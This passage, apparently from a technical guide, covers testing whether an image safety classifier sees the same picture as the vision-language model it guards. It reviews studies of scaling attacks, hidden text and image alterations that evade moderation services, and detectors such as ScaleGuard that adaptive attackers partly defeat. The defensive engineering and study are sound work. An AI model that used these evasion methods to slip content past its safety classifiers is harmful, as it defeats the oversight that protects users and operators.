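|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the classifier's own view | 420 | 6 | 426 |
| Not flagged in the classifier's own view | 30 | 544 | 574 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags a similar share of images in both views, 42.6% in its own and 45.0% in the model's. But it misses 30 of the 450 images it would flag if it received the model's view, or 6.7% (95% confidence interval about 4.7% to 9.4%).

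McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether chance could explain the imbalance. It ignores the 964 images with the same verdict in both views and compares the two kinds of disagreement:

statistic = (30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 576 / 36 = 16.

If neither view made a flag more likely, the 36 disagreements should split roughly 18 to 18. A statistic above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and one of 16 or more about once in 16,000 tests. The classifier's own view clearly makes it flag fewer images.

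The test detects only an imbalance between the two kinds of disagreement. If there had been 30 disagreements in each direction, the statistic would be 0, but the classifier would still miss 30 images that it would flag in the model's view. A report should therefore give both counts as well as the statistic.

Some disagreements may also be random. When Vohra and Xu sent a tenth of their images to the models again, between 84% and 100% of the repeated readings gave the same code as the first. Running the classifier twice on each view shows how many of its verdicts change at random.

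People then need to look at the 30 images, because extra detail can cause false alarms as well as correct flags. A score that jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 suggests that something important was missing from the classifier's view, but a small move across the threshold is weak evidence of a problem with that view. People should also check the six images flagged only in the classifier's own view, because shrinking may have created a false pattern or removed a detail that made the picture harmless.

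Testers can run the whole comparison with harmless images if the classifier accepts written policies, as *ShieldGemma 2* does. For example, the policy could ban pictures that contain a blue triangle. This measures how much accuracy the classifier loses because of the version of the image it receives, but not how well it applies its real policies.

### Plotting legibility against letter height

The paired comparison shows how many decisions a mismatch changes, and a legibility curve shows which letter sizes are at risk. The engineer plots the share of codes that each system reads correctly against the height of the letters in the original file. An S-shaped curve usually fits:

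share read = 1 / (1 + (h50 / h)^b),

where h is the letter height, h50 is the height at which the system reads half the codes and b is the steepness. If the guarded model's h50 is lower than the classifier's, then between the two heights the model reads most of the codes and the classifier misses most of them.

Vohra and Xu came close to measuring such a gap by testing the same models on larger and smaller versions of the same pictures. The table gives the h50 values for their largest canvas, 8,000 by 6,000 pixels.

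| Model | Larger view | Smaller view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14.4 pixels (high-resolution tier) | 24.8 pixels (standard tier's limits) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.0 pixels (high-resolution tier) | 21.3 pixels (standard tier's limits) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2 pixels ("high") | 26.7 pixels ("low") |

A classifier that read as well as Sonnet but received the smaller view would miss most codes with letters between 12 and 21 pixels high that Sonnet could read in the larger view. On the smallest canvas, the reading thresholds for the same two settings were almost equal, at 4.2 and 4.3 pixels, so a team that tests only small images will not find the problem.

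The published resize rules predict these results fairly well. For the two largest canvases, the high-resolution tier keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the standard tier, so h50 should differ by the same factor. The measured factor was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet on the largest canvas, but only about 1.55 for both on the second-largest. For Qwen3.8-27B, h50 rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across three canvases, even though its software had not shrunk any of them. Calculating h50 from the inventory therefore gives a good first estimate, but it can't replace measuring it.

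Reading half the codes is also too low a standard for safety. A cautious team could start the danger zone where the model reads 10% of codes and end it where the classifier reads 90%. With an assumed steepness of 6, that would widen the range in the Sonnet example from 12–21 pixels to about 8–31. *FocusVTC* (2026) uses a different strict standard, the smallest type size at which a model gets no more than 5% of characters wrong. It tested 15 fonts at eight sizes, using the same 30 passages of nonsense text each time, and found a limit of 9 points for Qwen3.5-9B in two common fonts.

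Many classifiers can't transcribe a code, because they return only a score. If the classifier accepts written policies, the engineer can write one that bans a single code, then test equal numbers of images with that code and with other codes. The images with other codes measure false alarms. If the classifier's categories are fixed, the engineer can apply its preprocessing to the images and test the VLM it is built on. That result is approximate, because training a VLM to be a classifier may change how well it reads.

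### View errors and judgement errors

A classifier's wrong verdict is a view error if the classifier would have been right given the guarded model's view of the image, and a judgement error if it would still be wrong with that view. Giving the classifier a better copy of the image fixes only view errors.

For images that people have confirmed as violations, the test can sort the misses:

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
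|---|---|---|
| Missed in its own view, flagged in the model's view | View error | Give the classifier the model's view |
| Missed in both, but the classifier can report the detail | Judgement error | A clearer policy, more training or another classifier |
| Missed in both, and the classifier cannot report the detail | The detail was lost in both views, or the classifier did not recognise it | A crop from the original file |

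In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) used questions about details to separate what a model sees from how it judges safety. They made 60 pairs of images that differed only in a small region, such as a traffic light that was red in only one image. Three vision-language models judged whether a request such as "Can I cross now?" was safe given the picture, and separately answered a direct question about the detail, such as whether the light was red.

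The models classified 78 unsafe images as safe. In 61 of those cases (78%), they answered the question about the detail correctly. They had therefore detected the hazard but misjudged it, so a sharper image would probably not have helped.

That share may not apply to dedicated classifiers, because the tested systems were general VLMs and each hazard depended on the picture and the request together. The plain question also pointed directly at the hazard, which made it easier to notice. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every miss happens because the classifier saw a different image from the model.

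### What benchmark scores leave out

Benchmarks of image safety classifiers mostly measure judgement errors. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 labelled images in 11 categories. The average F1 score was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking content but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Agreement among the human annotators was also only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

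The researchers started with 12,932 images and set aside 2,786 that the annotators could not label as safe or unsafe, such as blurry pictures and ones with unidentifiable text. Excluding these makes sense for a test of judgement, but it removes many of the images in which a small change of view could matter most.

*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its classifier labelled 92.0% of images correctly on one new benchmark and 91.3% on another. For the first, the researchers kept a harmful image only if four VLMs all agreed that it belonged in its category. This filter, too, would have excluded most images whose harmful detail was too small to survive the models' preprocessing. People labelled the second benchmark by hand.

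Newer classifiers score well on average but can do badly on particular categories. In *SingGuard* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter classifier reached an average F1 of 0.914 on images alone, compared with 0.857 for the best earlier open classifier. LlamaGuard3-Vision scored 0.0025 on weapons, so when it misses a weapon, the fault is probably in the classifier rather than in the version of the image it received.

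*SafetyPairs* (2025) tests judgement more strictly, using pairs of images that differ only in the feature that makes one of them unsafe. None of the general VLMs it tested as classifiers exceeded 76% accuracy, though those models are now old. An engineer can also use such pairs to check whether the deciding feature survives each component's preprocessing.

### Tests that alter the image

Metamorphic testing checks software without needing to know the correct output for every input. The tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the result, then checks whether the result stays the same. Running a classifier on two views of one file is a metamorphic test in which the product's own preprocessing makes the change.

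In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to moderation with a tool called OASIS. They examined 5,000 images from four social networks and found 240 in which someone had altered toxic content to avoid moderation. They derived 21 kinds of alteration from these images and applied them to pictures of toxic text. They tested five commercial services, using only text that each service had recognised as toxic. The table shows how often the services missed abusive text after some of the alterations.

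| Alteration | Google | Microsoft | Alibaba | Baidu | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour close to the background | 4% | 40% | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| Letters of different sizes | 36% | 70% | 20% | 36% | 8% |
| Rotation | 0% | 2% | 16% | 100% | 18% |
| Blur | 90% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Text split between frames of a GIF | 96% | 96% | 56% | 66% | 40% |

On average, the services detected 97.8% of 150 unaltered toxic images from the internet, but this high score gave little idea of how they would handle altered ones. Rotating the images always defeated Baidu's service and never Google's, so a team can't assume that its own classifier has the weaknesses reported for another.

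Some of these misses may have occurred because the altered images were hard for anyone to read. Wang and colleagues note that people also struggle with mirrored text, which most of the services missed nearly every time. Human raters gave the altered images an average of 4.46 out of 5 for still being toxic, but that average covers all 21 alterations. An alteration is a fair test only if people can still read the message, so each kind needs its own human check. The services have also changed since the tests in March 2023. *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (Wang, 2023) describes a companion tool for content that combines text, images, audio and video.

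More recently, *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Rekognition and Google SafeSearch with about 600,000 queries, using images altered in seven simple ways. It took each service's verdict on the original image as the baseline and counted how many unsafe verdicts became safe. Like the paired comparison, this separates the effect of the alteration from disagreements about policy.

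On 1,000 pornographic images, removing the colour changed 1.1% to 4.2% of the unsafe verdicts. Inverting the colours changed 6.3% of them for Google, 8.1% for OpenAI and 44.0% for Amazon. OpenAI's rates were higher on the *UnsafeBench* images, at 16.3% without colour and 34.7% with inverted colours.

The study counted unsafe verdicts that became safe, but not safe verdicts that became unsafe. It also didn't retest the unaltered images, so we can't tell how many of the smaller changes were random. The study included a collection of hateful memes, but OpenAI's hate category does not apply to images. The memes the service flagged must have triggered other categories, so those results are little evidence of how well it detects hate.

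These studies show that a classifier's verdict can depend on small changes to a picture, so it is worth testing whether the classifier and the model it guards see the same image. None of the studies changed the image to match what a guarded model receives, and they don't show how often the two images differ in real products.

### Hosted services

An engineer can't save the tensor inside a hosted service, but other evidence can narrow down what the model receives. Many services report how many tokens an image used. Vohra and Xu calculated the expected number from each vendor's resize rule, and it matched the reported number for every eye-exam image the services accepted. A match supports the assumed size but gives no evidence about the resampling filter, colour or transparency.

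For Gemini, even the size is uncertain, because the service uses about the same number of tokens for a small image as for a huge one. The eye exam gives a better estimate. It suggests that the long side of the image Gemini 3.8 Flash receives is about 1,300 pixels on the "low" setting, about 1,700 on "medium", 2,300 to 2,600 on "high", and 3,100 to 3,400 on "ultra high". The true figures may be lower, because some of the letters used for the estimate were close to the smallest size in the test.

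Hosted classifiers provide less information because they return only scores or labels. OpenAI's service returns scores with about 15 digits. If repeated calls with the same picture give identical scores, an engineer can add a small harmless mark and check whether any digit changes. If only larger marks change the scores, the small one probably never reached the classifier's model. The response also lists the categories the service assessed for the image, so the engineer can ignore zeros for the others. This test won't work with SafeSearch, which returns one of only a few likelihood levels.

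A score that stays the same whatever the picture shows suggests that the classifier isn't receiving the content. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports this for two text-only classifiers placed in front of VLMs. When requests arrived as images, the classifiers blocked none of the 100 harmful ones and none of the 200 harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have made the classifiers look inaccurate, when they had received nothing to assess.

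If a system that can answer questions correctly reports a random code in an image, that proves enough detail reached the model to read it. A wrong answer doesn't prove the detail was lost, because the model may have received it and misread it. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the system will judge a real violation correctly or withstand an image made to exploit a particular resampling filter.

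None of the seven models in the eye exam regularly claimed to have read codes that were far too small to read. But when real photos lost a detail, Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of cases and Claude models in 5% to 9%. The test should therefore ask the model for an exact code rather than whether it can see one.

### Repeating the test

A saved set of test images and digests makes the test easy to repeat. After a library update, the engineer runs the same files through the preprocessing software and compares the new digests with the old ones. If they all match, the update did not change how the software prepares those files.

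A new model needs the full test even if its input is unchanged. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 4 receives the same number of tokens per image as Gemini 3.8 but can find targets less than half as wide, measured in tokens, as those Gemini 3.8 can find. So an upgrade can widen the gap between what the guarded model and an older classifier can detect, even if the images each receives stay the same.

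A larger input can also make results worse. On 14 architectural drawings, GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode gave each symbol more tokens, but its F1 score for finding the symbols was 0.33, compared with 0.89 when the drawings were 1,600 pixels wide. Shi and colleagues recommend testing any new way of sending images by making a few paired requests that show the same region at different sizes.

Hosted classifiers can change without the customer doing anything, and OpenAI warns that teams relying on its scores may need to recalibrate. Sending the classifier a small set of marks every week would reveal many of these changes.

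### Mistakes that spoil the test

- Saving the model's view as a JPEG before giving it to the classifier. Compression creates a third view, which PNG avoids.
- Changing the blocking threshold between the two runs, so that the verdicts no longer depend on the picture alone.
- Counting errors as safe verdicts. OpenAI's moderation results can contain an error in place of scores, and some models reject large images outright.
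- Using automatic transcriptions as the correct answers. When people checked the test and validation labels for *Hawkeye*, they changed 56% of those for photos and 20% of those for videos.
- Giving the classifier information it won't have in production. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a classifier blocked 28 to 30 of 100 disguised requests as an attacker would send them, but 98 when it received the plain requests behind them.
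- Crediting the classifier with the guarded model's refusals. In another of their tests, a system with a text-only classifier refused 91 of 100 harmful requests sent as images, but the classifier had blocked none of them.
- Trying many versions of an image and counting any change of verdict. When Alecci and colleagues increased the strength of four alterations without limit, 86% to 100% of the flagged images passed OpenAI's service at some point, but by then some may have been unrecognisable.

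## Screening incoming images for mismatches

Testing a system with harmless marks shows which mismatches are possible, but not which uploads contain one. Screening checks each incoming image for signs that it will show something different after resizing. Transparent areas, extra frames and rotation tags don't have to be inferred from such signs, because the file records them explicitly.

### Four detection methods

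The simplest method shrinks an image to the size the model receives, enlarges it to its original size and compares the result with the original. An ordinary photo becomes blurred but stays recognisable. If shrinking reveals a different picture, the enlarged copy shows that picture and differs greatly from the original. Software can measure the difference with mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between matching pixels, or with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure.

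Documents can set off this check even when nobody has altered them. Suppose small black print covers 5% of a white page and shrinking blurs it into an even grey. The error is then

MSE = 0.05 × 0.95 × 255² ≈ 3,089.

*Decamouflage*, a detection system from 2020, flags an image when this error reaches about 1,715, so it would flag the harmless page.

Another method filters the image and compares the result with the original, because the pixels that an image-scaling attack changes often stand out from their neighbours. *Decamouflage* uses a minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the darkest one nearby. A more precise filter replaces only the pixels that the resizing method will use, using values from the pixels around them. A large change suggests that those pixels belonged to another picture.

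Frequency analysis looks for regular spacing. Software can describe any picture as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual shading to fine stripes, and the frequency spectrum records the strength of each. An attacker has to change pixels near the sample points, which are one scale ratio apart, so the changes repeat across the picture:

number of repeats = source width / scale ratio = output width.

When an image shrinks from 896 to 224 pixels, an attacker's changes repeat 224 times across it and produce a peak at that frequency in the spectrum. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck use this rule to search only where an attack would leave peaks. The defender therefore needs to know the output size, and needs to run a separate search for each size if a product's components use different ones.

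Images without an attack can have peaks in the same places. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Spectral Peaks* that AI-generated images often have peaks from patterns that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels. JPEG compression leaves an 8-pixel grid, and earlier resizing or rotation also leaves traces. Shrinking a JPEG from 1,792 to 224 pixels gives a scale ratio of 8, so the compression grid could produce peaks exactly where the detector checks for an attack.

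The remaining method is to read the text in an image at several sizes and flag words that appear only in the small copies. Li and colleagues tested one picture on five models. All five read the hidden words at 32 to 128 pixels, but only three did at smaller sizes and none did at larger ones.

| Method | What it assumes | Ordinary images that may set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink, enlarge and compare | Ordinary images lose little when they shrink | Small print, screenshots, gravel, dense leaves |
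| Filter and compare | Hidden pixels stand out from their neighbours | Stars, glitter, thin lines, grainy night photos |
| Look for frequency peaks | The changes are regularly spaced and the output size is known | Radiator grilles, blinds, woven cloth, AI-generated pictures, images that someone has already resized |
| Read text at several sizes | The hidden content is text that a model can read in a small copy | Flower beds that spell a town's name, signs made of small lights, close-ups of printed dots |

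Quiring, Müller and Rieck show a photo of a radiator grille with natural peaks. Most of the other examples of false alarms are inferred from how the methods work, and published counts are hard to find.

### How the early detectors performed

*Decamouflage* combines the enlarging, filtering and frequency checks by majority vote. The paper set the thresholds using 1,000 original and 1,000 manipulated images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, then tested the system on 1,000 of each from Caltech-256, a collection of object pictures. The system classified 99.9% correctly with thresholds based on examples of the attack, and 99.8% with thresholds based only on original images.

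The reported error rates are inconsistent. Under the paper's definitions, the system in the first of these tests missed 0.2% of the attacks and raised no false alarms, but the precision and recall figures imply that it missed no attacks and raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary images. Which result is correct determines whether the system is usable on a platform with millions of uploads.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck compared 19 methods in a harder test. They used 585 ordinary photographs from ImageNet and 585 manipulated ones for each of seven combinations of library and filter, with varied scale ratios. They set each threshold to flag 1% of the ordinary images in one half of the data and tested it on the other half. In one version, the hidden picture replaced the whole image, and in the other it added only a small black square. The table compares some of the methods' accuracy with the results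 in *Decamouflage*.

| Method | *Decamouflage*'s own test | 2023 test, whole picture | 2023 test, small square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink, enlarge, compare by MSE | 99.9% | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Shrink, enlarge, compare by SSIM | 99.0% | 76.2% | 49.5% |
| Minimum filter, compare by SSIM | 99.3% | 85.2% | 49.8% |
| Count peaks anywhere in the spectrum | 98.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Measure distance from expected peaks | Not tested | 100% | 81.0% |
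| Measure strength at expected peaks | Not tested | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Repair the pixels used in resizing, compare by SSIM | Not tested | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Repair those pixels, compare small patches | Not tested | 96.5% | 76.4% |

The peak-counting method never flagged an image, so it scored 50%, because half the test images were ordinary. It had been almost perfect in its developers' own test. A detector's results on one collection are therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

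Accuracy also makes the results for small marks look better than they are, because it counts passing an ordinary image as much as catching an attack. The best method was 89.8% accurate and wrongly flagged 1.1% of ordinary images, so it caught about 81% of the attacks. The patch method was 76.4% accurate but caught only about 54% of them.

### Attackers who know the detector

*Decamouflage* argues that an attacker would struggle to evade several checks at once, but it does not test this. It does examine the manipulated images that its checks missed. Commercial services from Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent failed to recognise the hidden picture in most of them, so these attacks mostly failed even though they evaded detection.

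Quiring, Müller and Rieck tested adaptive attacks against the frequency methods, which had performed best until then. Adding decoy peaks reduced the distance method's accuracy from 100% to 62% for whole pictures, while the attack still succeeded 99% of the time. For small squares, accuracy fell to 33%. Weakening the real peaks also defeated the strength method, although for whole pictures this lowered the contrast and made the attack less reliable.

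The researchers expect the enlarging method to hold up better because enlarging uses every pixel of the small copy, so a picture that appears in that copy will also appear in the enlarged one. Their evidence for the repairing filter comes from earlier tests of its use in preventing attacks. They ran no new adaptive attacks on either method, and they warn that an attacker might evade the patch method by spreading a mark over several patches. They recommend combining frequency and pixel checks.

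Screening also works best on the original upload. When the researchers saved the images with small squares as heavily compressed JPEGs, the strength method's accuracy fell from 87% to 71%.

None of these tests covered adversarial examples. Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried frequency analysis on those in *DE-FIVE*. Their detector measures the balance between coarse and fine patterns and how widely the patterns spread across the spectrum. They report that a manipulated image had about an 87% chance of scoring higher than an ordinary one, and about a 95% chance when they also compared the model's internal data with data from 32 known malicious images.

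That second comparison requires access to the model's image encoder, so a customer of a hosted model can't use it. The prompt-injection test also included only 25 ordinary images, so it could measure the false alarm rate only in steps of 4 percentage points, which is far too coarse for a busy service.

### ScaleGuard and text in small copies

Zhao and colleagues also tested defences against 100 of their hidden-text images, using one open VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. As in their main experiment, an attack succeeded only if the model read the words in the small copy alone, which was 64 pixels wide in this test.

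Without any defence, 68% of the attacks succeeded. Area averaging, a median filter and a slight blur each lowered the rate to 67%. JPEG compression followed by area averaging raised it to 69%. Taking a majority vote over five copies of the image, each with random parts hidden, left it at 68%.

A likely reason is that these treatments preserve large shapes, including those that form the words. A team that already uses area averaging against image-scaling attacks shouldn't assume it also stops hidden words of this kind.

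The researchers' own detector, ScaleGuard, compares the text a model reads in one 512-pixel view of an image with the text it reads in nine smaller views. The smaller views cover every combination of three sizes (256, 128 and 64 pixels) and three resampling filters (area averaging, bicubic and Lanczos). ScaleGuard rejects an image if text that is absent from the large view appears consistently in the smaller ones. The researchers set its thresholds on 30 manipulated and 30 clean images, then tested it on other images.

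In a second test, the attacker had access to the finished detector. The attacker retrained the image generator once, using eight images that had evaded ScaleGuard, and then made new images from scene descriptions that neither side had used before.

| Result | First test | After one round of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images | 70 | 40 |
| Successful attacks without ScaleGuard | 43 (61.4%) | 17 (42.5%) |
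| Successful attacks with ScaleGuard | 17 (24.3%) | 6 (15.0%) |
| Manipulated images rejected | 28 (40.0%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Clean images rejected | 0 of 70 | 0 of 40 |

ScaleGuard rejected a smaller share of images after adaptation, mainly because fewer of the attacks would have worked without it. Of those that would have worked, it stopped 26 of 43 (60%) in the first test and 11 of 17 (65%) in the second. The adaptation was mild, with only one round and eight examples, and a persistent attacker could do more.

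The results also depend on what counts as reading the hidden words. Under a stricter rule requiring an exact match, ScaleGuard reduced the attack success rate from 15.7% to 5.7% in the first test and from 17.5% to 7.5% in the second. The second reduction is from seven successful attacks to three, so it could be due to chance.

The lack of false alarms is less reassuring than it looks. If a detector flags none of n clean images, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is

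1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This gives about 4% for 70 images and 7% for 40. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms. The clean images here also matched the manipulated ones, so they were not a sample of the menus, posters and screenshots that people upload.

ScaleGuard needs ten views of every image. Zhao and colleagues did not report how much time this adds, and they call for tests of its speed and tests on a wider range of clean images.

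### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a platform receives 10 million images a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is manipulated. Its detector catches 90% of the manipulated images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary ones. These figures are invented, but the false-positive rate is a tenth of the one Quiring, Müller and Rieck set their thresholds to allow.

The platform receives 100 manipulated images a day, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 ordinary images. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct, as the general formula shows:

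share of alarms that are correct = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

where d is the detection rate, b is the share of images that are manipulated and f is the false-positive rate.

The same detector is much more useful on a collection already under suspicion. For example, a team might check 10,000 training images from an unknown supplier, of which 1 in 100 is manipulated.

| | Public platform, per day | Suspect training set |
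|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Manipulated images | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 90% |

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for half of the platform's alarms to be correct. Confirming that rate would require testing more than 300,000 clean images without a false alarm, hundreds of times as many as any of these studies used.

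If a person spent 30 seconds on each alarm, reviewing all the platform's alarms would take 84 hours of work a day, or nearly an hour for each manipulated image found. The computing can cost far less than this review. The fastest version of the enlarging check in *Decamouflage* took 11 milliseconds per image on a desktop PC, so 10 million images would take one such computer about 31 hours, though large photos would take longer.

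People may also misjudge the alarms. Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, showed 78 people, mostly students, pictures of cats and dogs from a training set that contained scaling attacks. At first, only two said someone had tampered with the images. In a quiz after an explanation of the attack and the dots it leaves, participants marked an average of 57% of the manipulated images as tampered with, but also 37% of the ordinary ones.

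At those rates, the platform's reviewers would confirm about 52 of the 90 real cases along with about 3,700 false ones. The quiz showed only the full-size images. A reviewer who sees the small copy beside the original has an easier task, because the hidden picture is plainly visible in the small copy.

### When screening is worth its cost

Screening makes most sense where manipulated images are relatively common, such as when investigating a suspicious account or checking a training set from an unknown source. It can also help a team that can't change how a closed product resizes images. More false alarms may be acceptable for an agent that can read private data and send messages than for an assistant that only answers questions.

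On a large platform, an alarm should trigger a step that takes little compute, such as having the safety classifier check the small copy as well. The 10,000 false alarms would then add only 0.1% to the classifier's work, whereas blocking every flagged image would reject about 10,000 harmless uploads a day.

Checking images in stages can make a slow detector practical. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) describes a defence against adversarial images that starts with a test that needs little computation, checking whether small changes to an image alter its content. Most clean images pass and skip the slower steps, and a powerful language model handles only the cases that need it.

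If a similar first check sent 1% of the platform's uploads to ScaleGuard, the detector would need 1 million views a day instead of 100 million. However, any attack the first check misses never reaches the second. If the first check catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, together they catch only 85.5%. The first check also has to suit the attack. A search for regularly spaced pixels would be a poor filter for ScaleGuard, because words formed by the large shapes in a scene may not leave such a pattern.

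Screening is hardest to justify when a team controls its own resizing software and a person would have to review every alarm. Quiring, Müller and Rieck recommend using detection in addition to safer resizing, not instead of it. A detector can reveal that an attack is under way and help identify the sender, but the images it misses still reach the model.

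## Giving every component the same image

Screening can catch uploads that exploit a mismatch, but it leaves the mismatch in place. Repairing the pipeline removes it for every upload, including accidental cases and attacks that a detector would miss. The first repair to try is making one standard image from each upload and giving that image to every component.

### One standard image

The upload service can make the standard image in six steps:

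1. Decode the main picture once, with one library, and ignore any other frames.
2. Turn the picture upright if the file has a rotation tag.
3. Convert the colours to sRGB.
4. Blend transparent areas with a fixed background colour.
5. Resize the result once, with a filter that uses every pixel.
6. Save it as a new PNG without metadata, embedded previews or an alpha channel.

Blending has to come before resizing. Otherwise, the resize can mix the invisible colours of transparent pixels into the visible pixels beside them.

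The safety classifier, the guarded model, the human reviewer and the user all start from the same file, which has one frame, one orientation and no transparency. This leaves little for later programs to interpret differently. For example, Anthropic corrects the orientation of images sent to Claude, while OpenAI warns that its models may misread rotated text and doesn't mention rotation tags. This difference doesn't matter if the application rotates the photo upright before sending it.

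Content stored in fully transparent pixels disappears from the image every component receives, so the classifier no longer has to detect it. Some harmless content can disappear too, such as white lettering that the service blends with a white background. The medium grey background that the PNG standard suggests would keep the lettering visible.

The standard image must also be small enough that later components don't resize it again. The table shows how the published rules apply to square images of two sizes.

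| Component | 896 × 896 pixels | 1,792 × 1,792 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier built on Gemma 3, without Pan & Scan | Unchanged | Shrinks to 896 × 896 |
| Claude, standard tier | Unchanged | Shrinks to 1,092 × 1,092 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| gpt-6-astra, "high" | Unchanged | Shrinks to 1,600 × 1,600 |
| gpt-6-astra, "original" | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The smaller size gives every component the same picture but loses detail. The 40-pixel letters in the earlier 6,000-pixel example would be 6 pixels high, compared with 12 at the larger size. But the larger picture costs more to process. At Anthropic's listed price for Claude Opus 5.5, a thousand images cost about $4.10 at 896 pixels and $16.40 at 1,792.

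A photo that isn't square needs padding to fit a classifier that takes square images, unless it is stretched or cropped. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) tested how padding affects ten VLMs by placing pictures on larger white canvases. Extending the canvas in both directions lowered accuracy by at most 10%, while extending it in only one direction lowered accuracy by 5% to 18%, even though this added fewer tokens. They attribute this to the images' unusual shapes. Padding a photo to a square avoids such shapes, but a safety classifier may respond differently from these VLMs, so it needs its own test.

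File size can also be a problem. Anthropic accepts images of up to 10 MB in base64, a text encoding that makes files about a third larger, but only 5 MB through Amazon Bedrock. A 1,792-pixel square image is 9.6 MB before compression, and a grainy photo that size saved as a PNG could exceed the Bedrock limit. The service can use a JPEG instead, as long as it creates the JPEG before the safety check and every component uses that file.

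With the standard image, users also lose animation, transparency and HDR highlights, and photographers may object to losing the full-size picture. Even so, faint text, pictures readable only from a distance and adversarial examples can all remain in the shared image, and the classifier can still misjudge what it receives.

### Checking the version that the model receives

Scanning the original upload and then shrinking it for the model defeats the purpose of the check, even though the original contains the most information, because the resize creates a picture that the classifier never received. In Lohn's experiment, the embedded photographs appeared at one output size and were unrecognisable at another. A classifier that "scans the original" also usually shrinks it to its own input size first, so it checks neither the original nor the model's copy.

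The classifier therefore has to check the image after the last step that changes it. The program that calls the model can enforce this by comparing the image's hash with that of the version the classifier approved, and sending the image only if the two match.

If the application gives the classifier and the model the same web address for an image, each downloads it separately, and whoever controls the server can send them different files. The application can prevent this by downloading the image once and sending the same file to both.

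A zoom tool that crops from the original image can reveal small print that was lost in the standard image, so each crop needs its own check before it reaches the model. Cropping only from the standard image avoids the extra check but adds no detail.

The rule also applies to people. If website visitors can download the original, approval of the standard image doesn't cover what they receive. The operator can withhold the original or check it separately at full size. Reviewers need the standard image to judge the classifier's decision fairly, but they may also need the original to investigate a suspicious upload.

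### Safer resizing

Even a single resize can reveal a hidden picture if its filter skips pixels. The simplest protection is to use area averaging or a filter that widens with the scale ratio. Quiring and colleagues tested both against adaptive attackers. The attackers tried to keep the hidden picture inconspicuous against Pillow's wide filters by making large changes to only a few pixels. Their success rate fell to zero for the bilinear filter and to one image in 120 for bicubic, and that image showed obvious traces of the hidden picture.

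To test area averaging, the researchers let the attacker choose the most suitable original image for each hidden picture. Even in the 100 best pairs, the hidden picture was always visible at full size.

These filters dilute the altered pixels without removing them. The remaining noise can make a classifier mislabel the original picture, even when the hidden picture no longer appears. Averaging can also blur structure the classifier needs, which probably explains the small loss of accuracy Lohn found on ordinary images.

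Quiring and colleagues' other defence repairs the image before it is resized. Their software identifies the pixels that the resampling filter will use and replaces each with a value taken from surrounding pixels that the filter won't use. One version takes the median of those surrounding pixels and the other picks one at random. Both versions stopped every standard attack in the test. The table shows how well they preserved the classifier's labels across seven combinations of library and filter.

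| Version | Manipulated images that regained their original label | Ordinary images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 99.6% to 100% | 98.9% to 99.6% |
| Random | 88.1% to 97.7% | 89.1% to 98.0% |

The median version also withstood adaptive attacks until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, though changing 20% already left clear traces. The number of neighbouring pixels processed for each pixel grows with the square of the scale ratio, from 16 at a ratio of 2 to about 729 at 13.5. Both versions still ran much faster than the classifier, VGG19.

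The median version is weaker against the adversarial examples of Gao and colleagues, which only have to shift the median slightly, and changing a few pixels can be enough to do that. The table adds the median filter to their results for 1,000 photographs, with the same limit on the size of the changes.

| Queries | Classifier alone | With resizing, no defence | With resizing and the median filter |
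|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33% | 74% | 39% |
| 20,000 | 53% | 90% | 67% |

The median filter reduced the attacker's advantage from 41 percentage points to 6 at 10,000 queries and from 37 to 14 at 20,000, so it helps but doesn't make the resize harmless.

The random version resisted the attacks even when the attackers had full access to the model. Gao and colleagues explain that it gives every pixel in a neighbourhood equal weight when averaged over many random choices. Area averaging gives pixels equal weight directly and without the random noise, so it is the better first choice for a team that controls its own resize. Reconstruction is more useful when a team has to keep a narrow filter. But it requires knowing the exact filter and output size, so customers of a hosted model can't rely on reconstruction if the provider doesn't publish the filter.

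### Why a safe filter still loses detail

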